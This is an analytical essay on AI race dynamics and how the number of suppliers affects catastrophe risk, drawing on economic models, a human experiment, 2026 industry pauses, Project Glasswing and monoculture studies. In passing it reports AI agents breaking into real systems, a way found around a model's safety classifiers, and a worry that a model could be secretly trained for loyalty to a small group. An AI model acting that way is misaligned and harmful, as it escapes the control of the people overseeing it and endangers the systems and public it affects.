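Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes at least that much hazard. If one rule set the same research share for every lab, the hurdle would be just *r*. All the labs would arrive together, so none could take the prize from another, and whoever set the rule would count the danger to all of them.

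With three labs, Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half. At these values, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by about 2.5. The hurdle is about 8.3%, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The term *Nr* contributes 0.75% and the contest for the prize contributes 7.5%.

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
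|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Adding a third lab makes each lab do more than four times as much research. With four labs, each already spends everything on research except the 5% reserved for safety, so adding a fifth does not change how much research each lab does.

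### What the numbers assume

The row for three labs contains Gan's inputs, not his results. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, taken from a worked example. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research and chose *κ* to make this the best choice for each of three labs. The rows for two, four and five labs are results of the model, but they depend on these inputs.

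The results depend heavily on the starting points. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle for three racing labs falls to 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the risk from 25% to about 4%. Below roughly 12%, no value of *κ* produces the assumed behaviour, because the labs would use more than half their compute for research even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Those figures aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than Gan's, but anyone who thinks they apply to such a takeoff can't use the table.

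The baseline also assumes that total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each of five labs carries a fifth of the danger. Gan made this assumption to isolate the effect of rivalry. It removes the independent accidents that usually make extra suppliers dangerous, so the whole increase in the table comes from labs hurrying.

Gan also solves a version with a fixed hazard per lab, so that a new lab brings its own danger with it. The hurdle becomes

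*V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π*,

where the 3s stay the same however many labs there are, and *π* falls as *N* grows because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the labs stand to gain. This hurdle is 7.5% with two labs, peaks at 8.3% with three, and is back to 7.5% with five. Each of five labs therefore goes exactly as fast as each of two, and slightly slower than each of three. But there are more of them, so total hazard is two and a half times as high with five as with two. Interpolating between Gan's published results gives a probability of catastrophe of roughly 55% for two labs and 86% for five. Gan reports that total risk rose with every added lab from one to five in his calibrated cases, but doesn't claim that it always must.

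The two versions give similar totals for different reasons, so they have different policy implications. If extra labs mainly make the others hurry, a speed limit removes most of the harm from having many labs. If each lab adds its own hazard, five labs are still more dangerous than two under the same speed limit.

The results also depend on the size of the prize and the value of a head start. If a lead counted for half as much, three labs would spend 8% of their compute on research, and the risk would be 49%. A lead might count for less if customers could easily switch to a better model released later. Gan's main claim, that the contest for the prize explains most of the gap between racing and a common rule, depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after making each lab count all the hazard it adds closes only 39%. If the full-speed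 risk is 25%, the contest explains only 44% of the gap when averaged over the two orders.

### Publishing everything

Surprisingly, the hurdle in the model falls to *r* if every lab publishes all its findings about capabilities at once, so that all labs work from the same knowledge. No lab can then get ahead, so speeding up no longer improves its odds of winning the prize. A lab's research also brings every lab's arrival forward and raises the shared hazard in the same proportion. Each lab therefore weighs the danger against the benefit of arriving sooner exactly as a common rule would.

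Economists usually worry that companies will do too little research if rivals can copy it for free. Gan's result relies on the same effect, but here doing less research is an advantage because research creates the danger.

Real releases fall well short of this ideal. A lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start, which brings back part of the race. Labs also keep some research secret, and an open-weight model shows users what the lab built without necessarily explaining how. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who can read what American labs publish, and deliberate misuse. A published finding that stops companies from racing could still help a group that wants to build a weapon, so the result supports open publication only where loss of control is the main danger.

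### One lab's restraint against a common rule

One company that slows down achieves something in the model, but far less than a rule for all. These are Gan's results for three labs, starting from 50% research and a 75% risk:

| Research share that one lab adopts | Research share the other two choose | Risk if only that lab slows | Risk if all three adopt the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
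| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, one lab acting alone achieves less than a third of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from the lab's own third of the hazard. If the other two carried on at 50% while one lab almost stopped, the risk would be about 61%, so the other two slowing down lowers it by only another four points. One lab's caution still helps more than the "someone else will" argument implies, because its rivals don't replace the danger it removes.

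When labs are behaving almost alike and one slows down slightly, its rivals may slow down too or speed up. With *N* labs, they slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value of one lab's ordinary business, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's three-lab example, the prize is exactly at this threshold, 3 times the value of each lab's business. With five labs, the threshold is 15 times.

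Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about the effect of a lone company slowing down. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If one company can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down as well, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A company that can quietly drop its promise gives its rivals little reason to do so.

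They also find that splitting an industry into more firms raises the danger, but for a different reason from Gan's. They hold the industry's total resources fixed, so with more firms, each has less money and fewer chips, and a larger share of the total goes into speed. Gan gives each new lab its own compute. The fixed total better fits a merger or break-up of existing companies, while Gan's assumption better fits a new company whose investors bring new resources. Their model also has a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm expects to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Above it, firms keep racing even though each expects that winning would leave it worse off.

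Gan's common rule lowers the risk to 6%, but it is also harsh. Its research share of 0.06% almost stops research for nearly six years. This is the best choice for the labs only because the model ignores their income in the meantime and what the public loses by waiting for better AI. When Gan limits the delay in arrival to 12 months, the best share is 7.7% and the risk is 47%. That is still much lower than 75%, and it is a better guide to what a politically possible rule might achieve.

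### When rivals hold back without a rule

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps to it, so labs can't punish a rival for racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment in response to each other. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and there is no danger as long as neither firm is ahead of it. Once either firm gets ahead, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

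In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's, and safety advances at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. The result depends on the danger of racing ahead of safety, which they summarise as a single effective hazard rate.

If this rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra profit from both firms racing outweighs the danger, so they can't agree to keep pace with safety for good. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, the danger is great enough that a leading firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so racing at full speed throughout is not stable. Between these two values, both firms hold back if each expects the other to, and both race if each expects a race.

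In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two values are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard rate is 0.9. Two tied firms each earn 0.40, in units of their starting profit, if both hold back, and about 0.34 if they race. If a firm with a slight lead slows until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing, the firm earns 0.340 instead of the 0.345 it would have earned by racing throughout. That loss is only about 1.5%, but a firm that cares only about profit still won't slow down unless it expects its rival to hold back in return.

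Secrecy makes restraint harder. If companies keep new models internal for months, rivals see their progress only after a delay, and a cheater can build a long lead before anyone notices. In the middle range, restraint then lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh's firms use what they learn to check that the other is keeping the bargain. Armstrong and colleagues found that more knowledge made the race worse, but their teams act only once. A team that learns a rival is close behind gambles, and there is no later round in which to respond. Transparency therefore helps if companies have a bargain to check, and may do harm if they don't.

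Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms, so they can't show what effect a third would have. A third firm would probably make restraint harder, since any one of the three could break it and each would have to worry about hidden research by two rivals.

Fudenberg and Koh also conclude that a greater danger makes restraint easier, but David Tan disagrees. He analyses a game in which each of two players can deploy first, and a catastrophe would hurt both. A player who expects the other to go ahead faces the catastrophe either way, so its size doesn't affect the decision, and players deploy even when they expect to lose by it. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe widens the range of such cases. The two models differ on whether holding back makes the catastrophe less likely. Tan's conclusion holds if the rival will deploy regardless, while Fudenberg and Koh's holds if the rival would hold back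 too.

### An experiment on falling behind

The Anh Han of Teesside University and his colleagues have studied simpler races since 2020. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes the basic version for two teams. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions and moves one step, or ignores them and moves faster. The more often the winner skipped precautions, the more likely it is to suffer a setback or disaster.

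A simple calculation suggests how adding teams would change this. Suppose the first team to finish wins a prize, which is split equally in a tie, and a team that ignores safety has a probability *p* of suffering a setback but otherwise wins outright. If all *N* teams are careful, each expects 1/*N* of the prize. If one team ignores safety while the others are careful, it expects 1 − *p*, so it gains if *p* is less than 1 − 1/*N*. That threshold is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten. With more teams, the risk of a setback must be higher to deter a team from ignoring safety.

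Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the two-team game on people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed 338. Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In each round, a safe choice moved the company one step and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Against a safe rival, an unsafe choice earned 2.4 units and a safe choice earned 1. Against an unsafe rival, they earned 2 and 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending with each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, but might then lose everything. The chance of that loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafely.

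Both preregistered predictions failed. People took unsafe shortcuts about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their taste for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. A group with a 10% maximum, added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. One figure caption gives the opposite direction for this difference, but the regression results and the rest of the paper indicate that people were somewhat more reckless when the maximum risk was low.

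The finding in the title came from a later search through the data, and it is weak. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34% in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and 27% in another (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafely, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to do so again.

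The evidence for copying is stronger. After a rival's unsafe choice, a player's odds of choosing unsafely were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the version. In the preplanned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the ratio fell to 1.3 and just missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057). Every participant faced exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show whether more rivals make people less careful. It suggests that people respond more to what a competitor does than to the size of the risk, which fits the idea of a race. But the sums of money were small, and the danger fell only on the player who took the risk.

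### The pauses and the accord of 2026

In 2026 the companies began to talk about slowing down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace the frontier" so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing the frontier. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

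Some companies had already slowed down without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Besides OpenAI's two-week pause after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are consistent with the race models. In Gan's condition, a lab slows down when it sees more danger in going faster, and an attack by its own agents is a good reason to raise its estimate of that danger. The pauses were also short and covered only part of each company's work. A two-week pause is much shorter than the 12-month delay that Gan allows under his milder common rule. The pauses don't show whether restraint spreads, as Fudenberg and Koh think it could, because both companies were reacting to failures of their own models and not to a rival slowing down.

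On 29 September the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development.

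Gan argues that it therefore won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from arriving early. The audits might still make labs more careful. To see how much that could achieve, he raised the share of compute that every lab in his model puts into safety research from 5% to 25%. Three racing labs responded by putting all the rest into research, and the risk fell from 75% to about 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it fell to 4%. So the model predicts that the companies would lose part of any gain in safety by going faster. It doesn't cover how well the audits would work, for instance at catching the kind of faulty test environment that several companies shared.

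A rule that did limit speed would raise a legal problem, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products looks much like a cartel. In October, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients that even the accord's promise of regular meetings to set safety standards might raise antitrust concerns. Gan thinks regulators can separate agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices, but he doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. An act of Congress would avoid the problem and also bind companies that didn't want to join.

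In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber while it was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's announcement that month about automated AI research could matter more, because the company's policy makes any delay depend on having a significant lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can wait for its rival to catch up because both then hold back together. Anthropic has no assurance that its rivals would hold back too, so its promise protects the public only while they stay well behind.

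No American rule would bind Chinese companies, and American officials often cite China as the reason not to slow down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the danger lies in racing. The United States could lose the race, the two countries could go to war as each feared the other's sudden advantage, or neither could end up in control of what it had built. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American labs have more room to slow down together than is usually claimed, and racing ahead could prompt China to race too.

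## How additional suppliers can lower the risk

Extra suppliers do harm when each can have its own accident or when rivalry makes all of them hurry. Even so, some scholars of dangerous technologies have sometimes wanted more suppliers. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, for example, welcomed the slow spread of nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence between nuclear states

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that governments start wars when they expect to gain more than they lose, and often misjudge this because it is hard to predict who will win a conventional war. He thought nuclear weapons make the prediction easy, because an attacker can't be sure of destroying every enemy warhead in a first strike, and a few surviving warheads could destroy its cities. Even a small arsenal should therefore make a reckless government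 careful. Waltz wanted the weapons to spread gradually, so that each new nuclear state and its neighbours had time to adjust.

Scott Sagan of Stanford University answered that the weapons are looked after by organisations rather than calculating governments, and that organisations make mistakes and pursue their own interests. Deterrence is stable only if nobody attacks a rival before its arsenal is ready, enough weapons could survive a first strike, and nobody uses one by accident or without authority. Sagan found problems with all three conditions in American history. Senior officers in the early Cold War favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its forces, but civilian leaders overruled them. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for a saboteur and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring set off the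 wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Waltz replied that no such accident had led to a nuclear war, and that new nuclear states would have small arsenals, which are easier to control.

An example with invented numbers shows how rare nuclear war must be for deterrence to save lives. Suppose two rivals without nuclear weapons have a 2% chance each year of a war that would kill 100,000 people, which is 2,000 expected deaths a year. A nuclear war between them would kill 20 million. The weapons save lives overall only if the yearly chance of nuclear war from any cause stays below 0.01%, or once in 10,000 years. If accidents alone would start a nuclear war every 5,000 years on average, the weapons cause more deaths than they prevent, even if they deter every deliberate attack.

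Nobody can measure a chance that small. No two nuclear states have fought an all-out war, but India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both tested weapons, and roughly a thousand soldiers died. Waltz's supporters point out that the fighting stayed limited. Sagan stressed that Pakistan's army had planned the operation, apparently without telling the prime minister everything. In 2015 Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the statistics and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs. But there have been few pairs of nuclear states, so their data could easily miss a moderate effect.

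Even if Waltz is right, his argument applies only to deliberate attacks, and only when the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. A terrorist group may not care about retaliation, and nobody can deter a laboratory leak.

Two countries with equally powerful AI might deter each other, but they would first have to get through the years when one of them was ahead, and that may be the obstacle. Some strategists expect AGI to give whoever builds it first a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a country that believes this has a reason to attack a rival before the rival builds AGI. Sagan had the same worry about new nuclear states.

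### Defenders with the same tools

A more practical reason to want wide supply comes from software security, where attackers and defenders look for flaws in the same programs. If attackers will get better tools anyway, restricting those tools mostly hurts defenders.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. To give defenders a head start, it kept the model off public sale and shared it through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

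Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

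Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and they had patched 75. This was partly because the usual 90-day period for fixing reported flaws had not yet ended, but some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose attackers need *A* weeks on average to find a particular flaw and defenders need *F*, and that each side is equally likely to find it in any week it is still looking. Once defenders find it, they need another *P* weeks to fix it. The fix then arrives before the attackers find the flaw with probability

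*A/(A + F) × e^(−P/A)*.

The first factor is the chance that the defenders find the flaw before the attackers do, and the second is the chance that the attackers still haven't found it when the fix is ready. The search times below are invented, but the two-week patch time is Anthropic's average.

| Who has the AI tool | Attackers' search | Defenders' search | Time to patch | Fix comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
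| Nobody | 100 weeks | 100 weeks | 2 weeks | 49% |
| Defenders only | 100 weeks | 10 weeks | 2 weeks | 89% |
| Attackers only | 10 weeks | 100 weeks | 2 weeks | 7% |
| Both | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 2 weeks | 41% |
| Both, with a much better tool | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 18% |
| The same, with faster patching | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 days | 43% |

If attackers have the tool, giving it to defenders as well raises the defenders' chances from 7% to 41%, which is the argument for wide supply. But defenders are still worse off than when nobody had it, and they do worse as the tool improves, because patching takes up a growing share of the available time. The model leaves out one advantage for defenders, which is that a repaired flaw stays repaired, so a program with few new flaws may become much safer in the long run.

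People disagreed about whether Anthropic's limits were right. The software developer Willison (2026) accepted the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. SC Media reported that Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, criticised the June open letter about Fable 5 and noted that Glasswing would still keep Mythos's abilities from most defenders. Anthropic had partly conceded this earlier that month in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

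Others thought the argument was about the wrong problem. Vicens's *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropics Mythos AI model overstated* quotes someone with early access who said that for months or even years AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could handle. By this account, defenders needed more people to check and repair flaws, and more suppliers wouldn't help with that. A contributor to The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) concluded that such models favour attackers because many organisations can't change their systems quickly enough.

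OpenAI had its own programme for defenders, Daybreak. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, with members of a tier called Daybreak Blue to follow, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Astra avec de nouveaux garde-fous contre les usages malveillants*. In November it offered the stronger GPT-6 Cyber to another tier, Daybreak Red. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that the model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, and a report that it prepared patches for 948 possible problems in the Linux kernel at a cost of $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 per problem, which is cheap for defenders but would also be cheap for a criminal with an equivalent model. Some researchers objected that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against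 attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

OpenAI's entry helped defenders by giving more of them access. Thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, compared with about 200 organisations in Glasswing in June, and a defender whom one company turns away can apply to the other. Open-weight models widen access further because, as Tse and colleagues note, defenders can run them on their own computers without anyone's permission. However, attackers can do the same. Whether an extra supplier helps depends on how many defenders it reaches that other suppliers don't, whether attackers could have got the capability elsewhere, and how fast defenders can act on what they learn. The conditions for a benefit are hardest to meet for a new pathogen, because vaccines are slow to arrive.

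### One supplier, one flaw

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed operations. The crash hit so many organisations at once because they all relied on the same product. If they had been split evenly among five unrelated suppliers, a similar mistake by one supplier might have stopped about a fifth as many.

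Security specialists call such dependence a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can wipe out. As with accidents, diversity helps most when society can cope with a partial failure but not a total one.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even when no system fails. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm but gives both the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

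Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 3, 2 and 1 to an employer. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and an algorithm's ranking does so 60% of the time. These figures come from the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, the two people they hire are worth 4.47 in total on average, compared with 4.48 if both use their own judgement. When the algorithm wrongly puts the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas a firm that ranked the candidates independently might have hired them.

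The loss in this example is about a quarter of one percent, so the result is more surprising than alarming. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of other kinds of market.

The problem should shrink if companies sell different algorithms, as long as those algorithms make different mistakes. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared three commercial systems each for images, speech and text, using eleven datasets. All three systems of the same type failed the same person more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

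Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 language models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, but accurate models agreed more even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the quarter of applicants they rank highest. Only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview if the firms judged independently, but around 20% got none when each firm used a randomly chosen language model.

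AI forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. If every pair of *n* forecasters has the same correlation *ρ*, averaging their forecasts removes as much error as averaging

*n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.78, three suppliers are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and ten are worth only 1.25. The models may have already seen some of the answers in training, which would distort these figures.

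Similarity between models is hard to measure because even unrelated models will tend to agree if they get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some of it reversed. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so their data can't distinguish a hard question from one that all the models get wrong because of a shared blind spot.

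When three suppliers' models fail together, whether a fourth would help depends on the cause. If the models fail because they learned from much the same data, a model trained differently might succeed, but if the problem is just hard, it will probably fail too. The number of companies can also overstate diversity, because many products may be built on the same few open-weight models. Tse and colleagues warn that flaws in those models then spread to all of the products.

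### Rivals who test one another

Suppliers can also find one another's mistakes. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic judged that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with harmful requests, including ones about biological weapons. OpenAI found that in one test of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

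The exercise showed that competitors can test each other and publish unflattering results. But both companies had to agree to take part, and some of the results concerned models that OpenAI was already replacing, since it had released GPT-5 about three weeks before publication.

Testing has to be good enough to offset the risk that extra suppliers add. Suppose each supplier's product has one dangerous flaw, and each rival that tests the product has the same independent chance of finding it. The table gives the average number of flaws left after every supplier has tested all the others' products.

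| Suppliers | Tests needed | Flaws left if each test finds 30% | Flaws left if each test finds 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.47 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.20 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.40 | Less than 0.01 |

A second supplier reduces the number of undetected flaws only if a test finds more than half of all flaws. With weaker tests, the market needs seven suppliers before it has fewer undetected flaws than a single supplier would. Ten suppliers would leave very few flaws undetected in theory, but they are unlikely to run the required 90 tests for every generation of products. If the testers also share blind spots, as the studies of correlated errors suggest, extra tests find fewer flaws than the table shows.

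Scrutiny also happens without an agreement. Amazon, which sells its own AI models, found the way around Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to look, and a sole developer would have had no other company's failure to learn from.

The same rivalry can lead a company to use a real flaw against a competitor. Amazon's finding also led to a shutdown of nearly three weeks, although the public evidence suggests that the flaw was minor. Scrutiny reduces risk if rivals have enough access to test properly, the developer fixes what they find, and an impartial body decides how serious it is. Publishing model weights gives any researcher that access, but the developer's repairs reach only the users who choose to install them.

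### One AGI project or several

When OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015, its founders gave a political reason for having many suppliers. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Co-founder Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have overwhelming power. Sam Altman expected that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor, much as ordinary people collectively contain criminals.

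This argument assumes that defence roughly keeps pace with attack. If one person with a powerful AI can release a pathogen that a million well-meaning people with the same AI can't stop, spreading the AI makes things worse. OpenAI moved away from its original position. Its 2018 charter warned of a competitive race without time for safety precautions and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, said that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly.

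Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) considers whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts. Merging would remove much of the rivalry between Western companies and leave fewer separate systems for a thief to attack. A single project could also draw on the best security the US government has. Another argument for merging is that each extra project is another chance to build something dangerous, as in the accident formula.

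Forethought doubts these gains are as large as they seem. Regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them, and competition can also encourage companies to publish safety research and build safer products. If China responded to a merger by speeding up or trying harder to steal the technology, the race would continue between countries. A single project would also be a more tempting target for spies, and a large enough one might have more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller projects.

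Forethought's main worry is that a single Western AI project would concentrate power. The project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so others would have less access to them. It would be closely tied to the US government, and a small group could more easily use it to seize permanent control, perhaps by secretly training the AI to be loyal to them. Forethought's best guess is that merging Western projects would be bad overall, but it stresses that this is very uncertain and that nobody should be confident merging would be good.

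The note has almost no data behind it, because nobody has built AGI. The June dispute is a small piece of evidence about dependence on one supplier. One letter from the Commerce Department cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, but customers could still use GPT-5.5. If there had been only one project and it had received that letter, customers would have lost access to every model of that quality. The government could also have threatened to send such a letter to get other things it wanted.

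Supporters of a single project answer that laws could check its power in place of competitors. The project could let many companies build on its models, and Congress could limit how it used its money and influence. Forethought considers such rules weaker than competition, since the government could drop them once the project had become very powerful. Rivals could operate without the project's permission, although a government that wanted only one project could still close them down.

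Rivals can check each other's power only if they stay close. If AGI gives the first developer a decisive advantage, a company two years behind cannot restrain it. But in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader takes the greatest risks when it knows a competitor is close behind. Policies that keep rivals close to prevent one group from seizing control may therefore also make an accident more likely, unless a common rule limits how fast the rivals go.

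The argument about power also supports adding a second independent supplier much more strongly than adding a tenth. Two or three suppliers are enough to expose abuse and give customers an alternative, provided that they don't collude and that the same government doesn't control them all. Each further supplier adds less of that protection but can still have an accident.

*The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, January 2026) considers whether several governments should build AGI together. Such a project would have one set of systems to secure, and several governments would oversee it. Those governments would have to provide the checks that rival companies otherwise would, and any of them could leave with much of what it had learned and start a competitor.

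## Whether the size, intent or identity of the supplier matters

Counting suppliers leaves out what kind of suppliers they are, which governments care about. California puts its heaviest duties on AI developers with high revenue. The United States has banned a Russian company's antivirus software largely because the company is Russian. Some AI developers ask people to trust their good intentions.

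A supplier's size, intent and identity do not in themselves change the hazard. A working recipe for a pathogen is as dangerous from a charity as from a criminal. These traits matter only if they change the supplier's safeguards, the number of people its product reaches, or how far outsiders can believe what it tells them. For example, a chain of fifty key shops serves more people than a single shop, and a locksmith whose brother is a burglar worries the neighbours even if he seems to check every customer.

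### Large suppliers and small ones

Harm to ordinary users grows with the number of users, as Williams and colleagues point out for bad health advice from AI models. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, it harms 1,000 people when it has 100 million users and ten when it has a million. A hundred small chatbots with the same rate of harm, sharing the 100 million users, would also harm 1,000 people in total. A large supplier is therefore no more dangerous per user, but fixing its product prevents a hundred times as much harm as fixing one of the small chatbots.

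Large suppliers can also afford more testing and security because they spread the cost over more users. A $20 million testing programme costs 20 cents a user for the big chatbot and $20 a user for the small one. A thief needs only one copy of a dangerous model, so a company with few customers and weak security may be the easiest place to steal it. But richer companies aren't necessarily more careful. The developers whose agents got into real systems in 2026 were among the richest in the industry, although outsiders have also watched those companies most closely.

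A small supplier also has less to lose. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm a court holds it responsible for. A company with $30,000 that causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it no more than if the damage were $30,000.

Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. A precaution costing $3 million a year cuts the chance to 0.2%, which prevents $8 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying. But a company that has to pay for its accidents and owns less than $1 billion would save less than $8 million a year in expected payments, because it can't pay more than it owns.

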